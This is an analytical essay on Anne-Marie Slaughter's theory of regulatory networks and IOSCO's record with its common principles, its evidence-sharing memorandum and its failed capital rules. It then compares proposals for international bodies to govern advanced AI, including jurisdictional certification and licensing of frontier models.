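# IOSCO and Networks of National Regulators as a Model for International AI Governance

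## Slaughter's theory of government networks

In a transgovernmental network, agencies of different governments, such as banking supervisors or environmental regulators, cooperate regularly and directly rather than through foreign ministries. Such networks are one way for countries to regulate something that crosses borders when they will neither sign a treaty nor create a world regulator. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is the worldwide association of agencies that regulate securities markets (the markets in shares and bonds). It is a standard example because its members agree on common principles and help each other investigate without any treaty between their states. Some proposals for governing advanced AI are modeled on IOSCO. Which parts of the model could carry over, and on what conditions, depends first on how a body without legal force gets things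 done.

The theory behind the model is largely the work of Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar of international law. In *The Real New World Order*, published in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Slaughter (1997) argued that the state was "disaggregating", with its courts, regulatory agencies, ministries and legislatures each building their own relations with their counterparts abroad. She rejected two rival pictures of the world after the Cold War. In the first, which she called liberal internationalism, states would pass their common problems up to the United Nations and similar bodies. She thought this hopeless because states would not give up the power it required. In the second, "the new medievalism", states would fade while companies, campaign groups and other private actors took over much of their work. She thought this mistaken because private pressure is a poor substitute for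 law.

In *A New World Order*, the book that grew out of the article, Slaughter (2004) cited as evidence for this the logs of US embassies, which record frequent visits by regulators, and the foreign-affairs budgets of regulatory agencies, which had grown while the State Department's shrank. One of her students reported spending an entire summer at the Canadian Embassy arranging such visits.

Slaughter (2001), in *The Accountability of Government Networks*, recounts that the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had described "transgovernmental relations" in 1974. They meant direct dealings between sub-units of different governments that cabinets and chief executives do not control or closely guide. Slaughter's definition is looser: "a pattern of regular and purposive relations among like government units" working across borders. It includes finance ministers who meet because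 their presidents told them to, as well as regulators who make contact on their own initiative. To this earlier work she added a claim about the scale of such networks, and a much bolder claim that they could serve as the framework of a world order.

The argument for the bolder claim starts from what Slaughter calls a "tri-lemma". People need rules that work globally, but they do not want a central world authority to make them. They also want the rule-makers to be government officials whom they can hold to account, which rules out leaving the job to loose coalitions of experts, charities and firms. Networks of national officials seem to meet all three demands. In 1997 Slaughter had called the UN-centred ideal "infeasible at best and dangerous at worst", and many readers thought she wanted to abolish international bureaucracies. She flatly denied this in a 2004 talk. In the book, networks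 work beside international organisations and often inside them, and states still act as single units when they must, above all in decisions about war.

### Three kinds of network

Slaughter sorts regulators' networks by what their members do together. Members of an information network exchange experience and collect good practice. An example is the International Network for Environmental Compliance and Enforcement, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its Dutch equivalent founded. It holds conferences, gives technical help to environmental agencies around the world and publishes training videos.

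Enforcement networks tend to form where officials cannot enforce their own country's law alone. The environmental agencies of the United States, Canada and Mexico created one under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and Slaughter credits it with making regulation more effective in all three countries, especially Mexico.

In a harmonization network, regulators bring their rules into line with a common standard. Examples are the committees and working groups on product standards that multiplied under NAFTA and the World Trade Organization (WTO).

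These kinds of network overlap in practice, since investigators who share evidence also share methods. But harmonization networks, which go furthest in changing rules, typically rest on a treaty or an agreement between heads of government, so they are also the most tied to formal diplomacy. The main exception is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central bank governors of a dozen rich countries set up by agreement among themselves. In 1988 they adopted common capital requirements, which set how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. The decision was not formally binding, but the members put it into effect at home. Supporters and critics of government networks both rely heavily on this case.

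### How a network without legal force changes conduct

Members of a network cannot give each other orders. Within it they have only what Nye called soft power, the ability to get others to want what you want. But each member works for an agency with hard power, which can fine, license, inspect and make rules. Slaughter sees the "genius" of networks in this combination, and she describes several stages by which soft power turns into hard power.

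In Slaughter's theory, a government network's influence begins with information. Officials have far too much of it, so they pay attention to sources they can trust. A network can condense the experience of many countries into a code of best practice, a model law or a set of principles. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written standards that guide conduct without binding anyone. For example, a regulator in a small country may have to write rules for a new field while consultants promote competing schemes. She must choose one and defend her choice to her superiors. A code that her peers around the world have endorsed gives her a scheme to adopt and a way to justify it.

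Slaughter's best-documented example is public procurement, the buying of goods and services by governments. The World Bank wrote procurement guidelines for its own use. Its officials then advised the UN's trade-law commission on a model procurement law, which more than 20 countries used in drafting their own legislation. The example is weaker than it looks because the World Bank is a treaty organisation that lends money, and it had written its guidelines into every loan agreement. Some of the countries that adopted its standards therefore had loans to consider as well as advice.

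Networks also provide training. Many governments break international rules because they lack the staff and knowledge to apply them, and a network can supply some of both. The EPA offered foreign regulators more than 20 courses, and US competition officials spent months or years on secondment in countries from Poland to New Zealand. Trainees learn to run an agency the way their teachers do.

That leads countries to copy strong regulators' rules, which the legal scholar Kal Raustiala calls regulatory export. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) saw a foreign agency with similar rules and powers as an extension of its own reach, so it generally asked partners that lacked the necessary powers to seek legislation granting them. A country building a regulator from nothing saves years by copying a working model. Raustiala also draws on the economics of telephone networks, arguing that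 each agency that joins a scheme of mutual help benefits all the others, just as each new subscriber makes a telephone system more useful to existing subscribers. How far the copying goes depends on whether one regulator dominates the field, as the SEC did in securities. No single regulator dominated competition law, where Mexico moved towards the American model and Eastern Europe towards that of the European Union. A country may also consider the common rule and reject it for stated reasons, which Slaughter calls "informed divergence" and counts as a success of the system.

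The last element is reputation. People who meet often in a small group with shared professional values learn who keeps promises, and they care what the others think of them. The Basel Committee met four times a year, allowed each member at most two representatives, and could enforce agreements only through mutual monitoring and peer pressure. Slaughter acknowledges that this pressure has limits. Officials with a bad reputation in their network face embarrassment rather than the ruin that might follow in a trade association, and governments hate to censure one another, partly because they fear being censured next. She finds it hard to imagine regulators expelling a colleague even for corruption. She therefore puts more hope in setting conditions for admission. An agency that wants the status of membership will accept conditions to get it, and a network could keep applicants as candidates until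 they met them.

Slaughter's theory assumes that the officials in a network have real powers at home, because officials without such powers cannot act on what their peers persuade them to do.

Slaughter wrote in 2004 that there was still no "good empirical evidence on the actual degree of convergence" between countries' rules, let alone on how much of it networks had caused. Each step in her account of how information changes conduct is plausible, and she has good anecdotes for most steps, but the theory remains unproven.

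### Networks and treaty organisations

The clearest advantage of networks over treaties is speed. Networks usually use memoranda of understanding, which are good-faith agreements between agencies that neither the head of government nor the legislature has to negotiate, debate or sign. A treaty can take many years to negotiate, and legislatures must then ratify it. Often they must also pass a law to give it effect, which they frequently fail to do. In a network, the people who reach the agreement also carry it out. Slaughter adds, almost in passing, that the decision has to be "cleared domestically". If an agency needs a new statute before it can act, it must still wait for the legislature.

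Networks are also more flexible. Those that regulators start on their own have few by-laws and hardly any staff, and their members can replace a code of practice as soon as they find a better one. Because networks admit agencies rather than states, unlike treaty organisations, a competent central bank can join whatever the other members think of its government, and a few willing regulators can begin without waiting for others.

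Agreements between regulators are not legally binding, but in the 1997 article Slaughter argued that they are "self-enforcing", because each country can enforce its own law better if the others also keep to the agreement. This is convincing for catching fraudsters who flee abroad, since every regulator wants them caught and each gains from the others' help. The argument is much less convincing where a country stands to profit from being laxer than the others, because its regulator then has a reason to sign the code and ignore it.

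Slaughter acknowledged some of these limits herself. She wrote in 1997 that networks would be of little help against a serious economic or military threat, and that if a conflict with China was coming, "transgovernmentalism will not stop it". In the book she sets aside problems that touch vital national security or are highly sensitive in domestic politics, and she accepts that some problems need officials with real authority above the state, such as the WTO's judges. In the 2004 talk she named two ways for a network to become more than a "talking shop". National leaders can order it to produce a result and commit to carrying it out, or the network can attach itself to an international institution with power to implement its decisions. Both bring back much of the high politics that networks had seemed able to do without.

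### The accountability objection

Slaughter quotes several critics who see the informality of networks as the problem. The lawyer Philip Alston saw a retreat from fairly open political arenas "into the back rooms". Antonio Perez wrote of "technocratic elitism", or rule by specialists who mistake their shared professional outlook for neutral expertise. Sol Picciotto observed that officials like the informality and confidentiality of these contacts, the same qualities that deprive the contacts of legitimacy. Jonathan Macey argued that Japanese bureaucrats had colluded with foreign colleagues on the Basel capital rules to win themselves more discretion at home.

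A second complaint is that rich countries dominate the networks. They have the experienced regulators, so they fill the inner committees and write the codes. Admitting poorer countries does not fix this, because the new members then take their training and templates from the strongest ones. Powerful states also choose networks out of self-interest. The United States promoted an informal network of competition authorities as an alternative to a multilateral treaty. Slaughter explains that its views on competition law differed from those of important trading partners, and that it had much to lose in a formal negotiation.

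Slaughter replies in part that the fear is exaggerated. Many countries deliberately shield their central bankers from politics at home, so it is odd to demand more political control when the same people meet abroad. The Basel Committee and IOSCO also failed in further attempts to set common rules after 1988, which suggests that they are not effective conspiracies. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the rest of her theory. In the 2001 article, she rejected the claim that networks are harmless talking shops, arguing that spreading authoritative advice is itself a use of power. She also concedes in the book that the worry about unchecked rule-making could be more justified in the future, since she wants networks to become stronger.

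She therefore proposes, first, that officials should answer for what they do abroad exactly as they answer for what they do at home. In the United States, congressional committees would require every agency to report its foreign contacts, including their purpose and result, for the public record. Legislators would also form their own networks to monitor the regulators. *Disaggregated Sovereignty* (Slaughter, 2004) adds that international law should bind agencies directly, as well as their states.

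For relations between the members themselves she offers five norms:

- **Global deliberative equality.** A network should publish clear criteria for joining and admit, in some form, any country that meets them. Members then have an equal chance to shape the agenda and challenge proposals.
- **Legitimate difference.** Regulators should accept that another country does things differently unless its rule offends their own constitutional values.
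- **Positive comity.** Comity is the traditional deference of one state to another's official acts. The positive version asks for action: a regulator planning a step that significantly affects another country must notify its counterpart there, consult, and wait for a response before deciding.
- **Checks and balances.** Other institutions should be able to push back. A network of legislators might, for example, issue a rival to the regulators' code.
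- **Subsidiarity.** Decisions belong as close to the citizen as possible, and anyone who wants to move one upwards has to show why.

The domestic remedies are the stronger half of the reply. A legislature that knows whom its regulators met and what they agreed can summon and overrule them, which answers much of the complaint about back-room dealing. But this works only in countries whose legislatures are able and inclined to do it. Slaughter herself describes legislators as the most parochial of officials, wary of foreign trips that voters will call junkets.

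The five norms do less to answer the charge of technocracy, because they mostly govern how regulators treat one another, while the charge is about how regulators treat the public. The norms are informal by design, so a regulator who breaches one faces only the disapproval of colleagues, who by Slaughter's own account dislike censuring each other. Positive comity, one of the five, was more demanding in its original form, a 1991 agreement that let American and European competition authorities ask each other to open cases. Critics objected that no government will prosecute its own citizens purely for a foreigner's benefit, and Slaughter reduced the general norm to notice and consultation.

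Slaughter's reply is weakest on the dominance of rich countries. Deliberative equality still lets a network require applicants to have reached a certain level of economic development, which can exclude the countries the norm should protect. Slaughter admits that even for countries that get in, having a voice "does not guarantee that you will be heard". A deeper difficulty is that peer pressure works best in small, selective, like-minded groups, while fairness calls for large and varied ones. She sees the danger of turning every network into a miniature United Nations, and points to the Commonwealth and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC as bodies that are broad but still informal. Neither is known for getting its members to adopt demanding rules. A network that admits members as widely as the norm requires will probably lose some of the peer pressure that made members keep its agreements.

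## IOSCO's record: shared evidence, common principles and failed capital rules

IOSCO began in 1974 as an association of securities regulators in the Americas and opened to the rest of the world in 1983. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, its members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, in more than 130 jurisdictions (mostly countries, but also places such as Guernsey that have their own regulators). Its more than 200 members include secondary regulators and stock exchanges, but only the main securities regulator of each jurisdiction has a vote. A board of 35 regulators governs the organisation and sets its standards, largely by consensus. The secretariat in Madrid has only about 30 staff, so officials of the national agencies do most of IOSCO's work.

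### The common principles

In 1998 IOSCO adopted its Objectives and Principles of Securities Regulation. The objectives are to protect investors, to keep markets fair, efficient and transparent, and to reduce systemic risk, the danger that one failure will spread through the financial system. The 38 principles are soft law, and countries have a lot of freedom in how they apply them. Under Principle 7, for example, regulators should regularly review which products and activities fall outside their rules, but countries can organise the review as they like.

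A regulator first assesses its own adoption of the Principles, using a published methodology that breaks each one into key questions. IOSCO's Assessment Committee also reviews selected principles across many jurisdictions. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use the Principles when they assess a country's financial sector, so a government has reasons to care about the result even if it cares little about IOSCO. A review of the principles on systemic risk and the scope of regulation found a high level of adoption across 55 jurisdictions, with most of the gaps in emerging markets. Another review looked at how 34 jurisdictions monitor their markets for abuse. Most had followed IOSCO's recommendations, but some regulators lacked the technical capacity to keep up with their markets.

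These reviews measure how far countries comply, but they don't show whether IOSCO is the reason. In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (2010), David Bach and Abraham Newman examined whether regulators' international ties helped to explain when countries adopted and enforced rules against insider trading, which is trading shares on the basis of confidential information. They reported that such ties were correlated with convergence, which was some of the evidence that Slaughter had found missing in 2004. But the ties may not have caused the convergence, because a government that already plans to police insider trading has good reason to seek ties with foreign regulators.

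### How regulators share evidence

A securities regulator's powers stop at the border, but a fraudster can trade through a broker in one country and bank the profit in another. IOSCO addresses this problem with its *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002). Silvers (2020), in *Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators*, traces the memorandum to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which set off a wide effort to coordinate regulators across borders. The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and does not override domestic law, but it specifies in detail what signatories should do for each other.

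A regulator that wants to sign the MMoU answers nine questions about its legal powers and attaches the laws that grant them. One of seven verification teams, which include enforcement specialists from other members, compares the answers with the laws. According to IOSCO's *MMoU Frequently Asked Questions*, the applicant can respond to the team's draft report, a screening group then makes a recommendation, and the chairs of three IOSCO bodies decide. The screening covers only the applicant's legal powers, so a regulator can pass without ever having helped another regulator. An applicant that fails learns exactly which powers it lacks and can ask its legislature for them.

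A signatory, or another agency in its country, must be able to obtain records that reconstruct securities transactions, including the movements of money through bank accounts. It must also be able to obtain information on who really owns or controls local companies, and to take or compel statements. It must be able to pass all this to a foreign regulator even when it has no interest of its own in the case. Signatories declare that no domestic secrecy law should prevent this.

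Suppose the Australian regulator suspects someone of insider trading through a broker in Singapore. It writes to its counterpart there, setting out the facts, the records it wants, why they would help and which Australian laws the trader may have broken. The Singaporean regulator collects the records under its own procedures. It can also question the people involved and, where local law permits, let an Australian official attend and suggest questions. It is not supposed to refuse merely because the conduct would be legal in Singapore.

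The Australian regulator may use the material for the purpose it stated and for closely related ones, including a criminal prosecution. It needs Singapore's consent for any other use. It must also keep the material confidential. If someone makes a legally enforceable demand for the material, the regulator must warn Singapore before complying and claim any legal exemption available.

Singapore may refuse if helping would break its own law, if the request does not follow the memorandum, or if it has already prosecuted or punished the same people over the same matter. It may also refuse "on grounds of public interest or essential national interest". The memorandum does not define these interests, so each regulator decides for itself what they cover, though it has to give reasons for refusing and consult the regulator that made the request.

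IOSCO at first only encouraged its members to sign. In 2005 it began requiring new members with primary responsibility for securities regulation to sign, and in 2010 it asked existing ones to do so by the start of 2013. The trade magazine Global Custodian reported that 28 had still not signed when IOSCO adopted penalties later that year. Under the resolution on the penalties (IOSCO, 2014), non-signatories could not nominate anyone for leadership posts from September 2013, and IOSCO asked those who held such posts to step down from March 2014. Non-signatories lost their seats on policy committees in June 2014 and their votes that September. IOSCO also published their names and advised members to consider precautions when dealing with firms linked to the non-signatories' jurisdictions.

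By the end of 2024, only seven of 129 voting members remained outside. IOSCO had offered technical help along with the penalties, so the threats may not fully explain this result. Still, the episode is more encouraging than Slaughter's doubts about expelling colleagues suggest, because IOSCO kept the laggards as members while removing much of the value of membership.

IOSCO's *2026 Work Program* (2026) counts 131 signatories. They welcomed the latest, Belize, in May 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). Regulators exchanged information 6,359 times in 2024, up from 526 in 2006. If a signatory stops cooperating, the possible responses range from extra time and peer review to public notice, suspension and termination. IOSCO did not set time limits for handling such cases until October 2024.

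IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) expands the assistance signatories give one another to include audit papers and, where local law permits, freezing assets. Signatories with the fullest powers can also supply telephone and internet subscriber records. Members have been slower to sign than IOSCO expected, probably in part because many regulators would need new laws to meet the higher standard. Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* reports that Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined 27 earlier signatories in May 2025.

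### What changed after regulators signed

The number of exchanges shows that regulators use the memorandum, but not that it has improved markets. Its effect is hard to measure because governments usually change financial rules in response to a scandal or a market shift, which may itself cause later changes in the market. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Influence of Cross-Border Cooperation on Equity Market Liquidity* (2018) argues that the memorandum largely avoids this problem because investors, companies and even regulators had little control over when any two countries became linked through it.

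A link between two regulators begins only when the second one signs. The United States signed in 2002, Switzerland in 2010 and Sweden in 2011, so the American link with Switzerland dates from 2010 and the Swiss link with Sweden from 2011. In his 2020 study, Silvers used these staggered dates to compare markets before and after cooperation began. He found that cross-border enforcement increased and the cost of providing liquidity fell, which makes shares cheaper to trade.

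*Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett and colleagues, 2020) examined where investment funds put their money. Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States must follow American rules, but the SEC struggles to investigate them in their home countries. After a company's home regulator signed IOSCO's evidence-sharing agreement, foreign investment in these companies rose by $110 billion relative to companies from the same countries without an American listing. That comparison helps rule out explanations that would apply to every company in a country, such as faster economic growth.

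Silvers (2021) analysed country-level shareholdings across borders from 2001 to 2017 and attached the analysis to *Outsourcing and third-party relationships*, a letter to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. He compared the change in investment between two newly linked countries with the change between pairs that included only one of them. This removes the effect of anything that changed a country's overall investment in a given year. Links were associated with an 11% increase in investment, or roughly $1.8 trillion based on the average total of $16.8 trillion. The increase did not appear when he assigned false dates to the links.

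This is much better evidence of cause than the insider trading study offers, because the date of signature depended partly on how long a legislature took to repeal a secrecy law, and even on how busy the verification team was. Silvers accepts that he still cannot rule out other causes, such as a change that affected just those pairs of countries at just those times. Investment is also an indirect measure, because money may flow in when investors believe that regulators will catch fraudsters, whether or not they do. The increase in enforcement in the 2020 study is therefore the most direct evidence of whether networks work. All three studies test the memorandum, so they provide no support for the common principles.

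Silvers notes that the push for the memorandum came from heads of state who wanted to stop the financing of terrorism, so regulators were not acting purely on their own. This fits Slaughter's later view that a network achieves more when national leaders order it to produce a result.

### Verdier's objection and two failures

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier argued that enthusiasts for regulatory networks had generalized from easy cases. Regulators answer to governments, legislatures and industries at home, so they defend national interests abroad as other officials do. Verdier expected networks to work when every state gains from the same arrangement, but to fail when states want different versions of a common rule or when a state can profit by agreeing to a rule and then breaking it. Networks have no court to settle such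 disputes and few ways to punish states that break the rules or compensate those that lose out.

The collapse of IOSCO's talks on capital fits the first of these situations. After the Basel Committee's 1988 agreement on banks, IOSCO tried to set common capital requirements for securities firms, working with the committee because many European banks also traded securities. The SEC wanted firms to hold a large amount of capital against their shareholdings. British and other European regulators preferred a method that required less when a firm's holdings were diverse or offset one another. The two sides seemed close to a compromise early in 1992. Richard Breeden, who chaired both the SEC and IOSCO's technical committee, then rejected the proposed minimum as too low, and the talks collapsed that October.

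Each side was defending rules that its own firms already followed, as Verdier would expect. But the regulators may also have sincerely disagreed about how much capital was safe. Breeden was suspicious of the Basel agreement itself, and Slaughter cites an account of his charge that it had contributed greatly to a world recession. That agreement also threatened some countries' banks more than others, but the United States and Britain had first settled their differences with each other, and other countries could hardly ignore the two largest financial centres. In 1992, by contrast, the most powerful securities regulator objected.

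The dispute over Chinese audit papers concerned evidence sharing, which is supposed to be IOSCO's strength. Audit papers are the records behind an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. Around 2011, the SEC was investigating suspected fraud at Chinese companies listed in the United States and wanted the papers from their auditors in China. The auditors replied that Chinese secrecy law forbade them to hand the papers over directly. China's securities regulator had signed the multilateral memorandum in 2007, but for years the SEC could not get what it needed through the regulator either. In 2012 the SEC brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of five accounting firms. Four of the affiliates paid $500,000 each to settle in 2015.

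The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, had a similar problem because China would not let it inspect these auditors. In 2020 Congress passed a law under which companies could be removed from American exchanges if inspectors remained shut out. China signed an agreement with the board in August 2022, and that December the board reported that it had complete access for the first time.

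China's regulator may not have broken the memorandum. The 2002 text covers any document relevant to a request, but its list of specific records does not mention audit papers, and it permits refusal in the national interest. The screening questionnaire covers secrecy laws that protect trading, banking and ownership records, so an applicant could pass without saying anything about audits. The 2016 version names audit papers but keeps the exception for national interest. The case supports Verdier's argument well. The network could not make a powerful state cooperate when that state saw its own interests at stake, though the threat of losing access to American markets apparently could.

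The growth of the memorandum is harder for Verdier to explain. Some financial centres profit from secrecy, and Silvers notes in his letter that staying outside becomes more attractive as other countries join, because business that wants to avoid scrutiny has fewer places to go. Verdier's reasoning would predict many holdouts, yet nearly all of IOSCO's voting members signed. IOSCO adopted its penalties after Verdier wrote, and they suggest that a network can change its members' incentives when it has something they want. But the audit dispute arose over how willingly regulators answer awkward requests, which is much harder to check than a public act like signing.

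### Financial regulators and AI

IOSCO has begun to apply its usual methods to AI. On 25 May 2026 it published a toolkit for regulators supervising firms that use AI in capital markets. According to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), the toolkit sets out risks to look for, tools for supervising how firms govern and disclose their use of AI, and indicators for tracking adoption. A separate extract is for inspectors to take on site visits. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) notes that the tools are non-binding and apply to entities IOSCO's members already regulate.

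The FSB takes a similar approach for the whole financial sector. Its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposes 12 practices on matters such as the board's responsibilities, data, testing and human oversight. The report offers them to banks, insurers and other financial institutions as a menu of options and states that they are not an international standard.

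National regulators can give such guidance force because brokers and fund managers need their permission to operate. A regulator can ask which models a firm uses and who is responsible for them, and can penalise the firm if its controls break the rules.

The companies that develop the models are much harder for financial regulators to reach. Both documents treat them mainly as suppliers. The FSB wants firms to manage the risks of relying on an outside provider, including poor transparency and dependence on a few companies. A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) likewise highlights that the toolkit helps supervisors monitor concentration among AI providers. A bank can ask a developer for test results or a right of audit, but it has limited bargaining power if only a few developers can supply what it needs.

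Silvers's letter, about outsourcing in general, gives another reason for doubt. Supervisors often rely on contracts that give them access to a supplier's records, but he expects conflicts between national laws to make many of these contracts useless when the supplier is abroad. He suggested that supervisors approve a list of countries with adequate oversight and let financial firms buy important services only from suppliers based there. Since 2025, European Union law has gone further by letting the EU's financial supervisors directly oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical to finance, though they focus on whether the service is secure and reliable for financial firms.

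Regulators could occasionally use the multilateral memorandum to get evidence from an AI developer too. A signatory can demand documents from anyone who holds them, which would include an AI company with records of a model's role in market manipulation. But the memorandum works best where countries already have rules to enforce. When IOSCO reviewed crypto-asset regulation in October 2025, it found that regulators still made relatively little use of existing ways to share information across borders, because many countries were still developing their rules.

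Even a well-used channel would only help securities regulators enforce the laws they administer. If a developer sells shares to the public and misleads investors about the dangers of its models, a securities regulator can act against it for the deception, but the regulator has no general power to make the developer test those models or to stop their release.

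## Proposals for an international body of AI regulators

Because securities regulators have so little power over AI developers, an AI version of IOSCO would need different members. Several researchers have designed international bodies that could fill this role. Their designs have a lot in common with IOSCO but cite other precedents. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) both draw on two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an informal intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and assesses compliance with them. Neither paper mentions IOSCO or securities regulation. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution*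 (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) comes a little closer to the IOSCO model, because it counts the Basel Committee among the informal bodies that have worked well.

The choice of precedent affects how much pressure members would face to comply. A country that neglects ICAO's standards can lose its flights to the United States, while a regulator that stays out of IOSCO's multilateral memorandum mainly loses influence within IOSCO.

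### Informal bodies and soft law

Erdélyi and Goldsmith first proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in 2018. Governments would lead it, and companies and academics would take part. It would begin informally, issuing nonbinding recommendations, guidelines and standards in the hope of influencing governments before their national rules diverged.

They reach this design by working through six choices that states face when they set up a body together:

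- whether commitments should be binding
- whether the body can make decisions for its members
- how much information members must share
- whether to save effort on the first negotiation or on later disputes
- how large an administration to build
- whether the work will be mostly routine or mostly uncertain

The last three fairly clearly favour an informal arrangement. A treaty would take too long while unregulated products spread, a body that has not settled its purpose needs few staff, and nobody can predict AI well enough to write detailed rules for it.

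The first three are more awkward for their case. They expect that states will be tempted to break the rules, since AI could shift the balance of power, and that violations will be hard to detect. Both are reasons for binding rules and strong oversight, which they think will probably be indispensable in the long run. They still recommend soft law first because governments will not yet give up authority over matters close to national security, or share much information about such an important technology. Their argument is therefore based more on what states will accept than on what would work best.

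They leave open whether the body should ever become formal. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade grew into the World Trade Organization, while the Basel Committee has stayed informal. By 2020 they were also unsure that the world needed a new organisation, because the OECD, UNESCO and others had begun work on AI policy and one of them might take on the role. The OECD would first have to find a way to represent non-member countries.

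In *From principles to practice*, Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), of Italy's central bank, propose that existing regulators coordinate how they apply current laws to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They favor this approach because they consider a comprehensive international agreement unlikely in the near future. The participants would be financial, competition, data protection and telecommunications authorities, along with intellectual property offices.

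These agencies would first coordinate at home, as four British regulators do in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and then across borders. The forum launched an international network in June 2023, and similar groups from Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland attended its first meeting.

This is the proposal nearest to Slaughter's networks, since its members would be national agencies with real powers, and they would share expertise, data and AI tools without a treaty. They also have powers over developers that securities regulators lack. For example, a data protection authority can investigate how a developer used personal data, and a competition authority can examine its partnerships with larger companies. But privacy and competition laws barely cover the risk that a model could help someone build a weapon, and no one would check whether a country's supervision was good enough.

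Borgogno and Perrazzelli have a more basic worry that supervisors may not understand the systems they oversee. Private firms have better data and more computing power, and they pay higher salaries to the people supervisors need to hire.

### A governance organisation for advanced AI

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, begin with the jobs that international institutions might have to do, such as safety research and controlling the supply of chips. They then group these jobs into four possible institutions, but do not claim that this grouping is the best one. Starting with the jobs is sensible because an organisation that is a good precedent for one job may be a poor precedent for another.

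One of the four institutions is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, whose members would be governments and possibly also companies and civil society groups. It would set safety standards for highly capable general-purpose AI and help countries implement them, much as IOSCO does with its principles. Ho and colleagues leave open its legal basis and whether it should be a new organisation.

The body might also monitor compliance, which its proponents think could become necessary if states have reasons to undercut each other's rules. In the lightest version, countries would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. FATF, ICAO and the IMO go further by checking whether countries have adopted the right rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them. In the most intrusive version, inspectors would find and inspect large data centres, roughly as the International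 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. More intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on. IOSCO, which uses self-assessments and occasional reviews, falls between the Paris agreement and FATF.

Ho and colleagues question whether their proposed organisation could set standards quickly enough and whether states would have reason to join. International standards usually take a long time to write, while the most advanced AI models of one year are outdated and widely available the next. A small group of leading countries could move faster, but it might then struggle to recruit the rest. To encourage states to join, members could offer access to AI technology or computing power, or restrict imports of AI from countries that the organisation had not certified.

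They also note that many states adopt FATF's standards without being full members, because those states see the standards as in their own interest. Their source is a memorandum from FATF's own secretariat, which is hardly neutral. Part of a state's interest in complying may also be to avoid the consequences of being found non-compliant.

### How standards gain force through markets

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country's government oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but national authorities can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO's standards and, if it does not, can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises a foreign pilot's licence only if the requirements for obtaining it meet or exceed ICAO's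 minimum. A government that neglects aviation safety therefore puts its own airlines' business at risk, which gives those airlines good reason to complain.

Shipping works in a similar way. The IMO audits countries, and if a country falls short, others can detain its ships or refuse them entry to port.

FATF is closer to IOSCO in form, since the G7 governments created it without a treaty. Its assessors check whether a country has adopted FATF's 40 recommendations and whether its system achieves 11 practical outcomes. FATF puts countries with weak systems on a public "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere tend to treat business with listed countries as riskier, which makes payments slower and more expensive.

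These bodies help countries fix their shortcomings as well as exposing them. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four other countries joined ICAO staff in training local officials, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

IOSCO's penalties, by contrast, mostly fell on the regulators themselves. An agency is embarrassed if it loses its vote at IOSCO, but losing access to a foreign market costs an industry money, and an industry can often get a legislature's attention when an agency cannot. The threat of losing market access also appears to have ended the dispute over Chinese audit papers.

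A network of regulators could not keep out foreign AI by agreement alone. The FAA can keep out foreign airlines because American law gives it that power, and AI regulators would need similar laws.

Trager and colleagues offer some evidence that such pressure works. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. In aviation, they point out that accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. These figures are less persuasive because aircraft also improved enormously over those 75 years.

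Erdélyi and Goldsmith are much more sceptical of pressure. They argue that coercion destroys a rule's legitimacy, so changes forced on weaker countries are symbolic and do not last. The FATF figures are evidence against the strong form of this claim, since compliance doubled over a decade. But they do not refute it, because a country can pass a law to get off a list and then barely enforce it, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

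### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues want to apply the same method to civilian uses of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Their proposed International AI Organization has almost the same name as the body Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed, but it would be much stricter. Through jurisdictional certification, it would check whether each country's regulatory system, rather than each firm, meets common standards.

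National regulators would carry out most of the regulation. In one version, they would license models trained with more than a set amount of computation, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The suggested thresholds were 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre, and regulators would have to adjust the model threshold as training methods improved. A developer would have to describe its training plans in advance, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

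The international body would then judge whether each country had adopted the standards and could reliably enforce them. This is a more demanding test than IOSCO's, whose verification teams examine only a regulator's legal powers. Countries without the means to build a regulator could ask the international body to monitor their companies.

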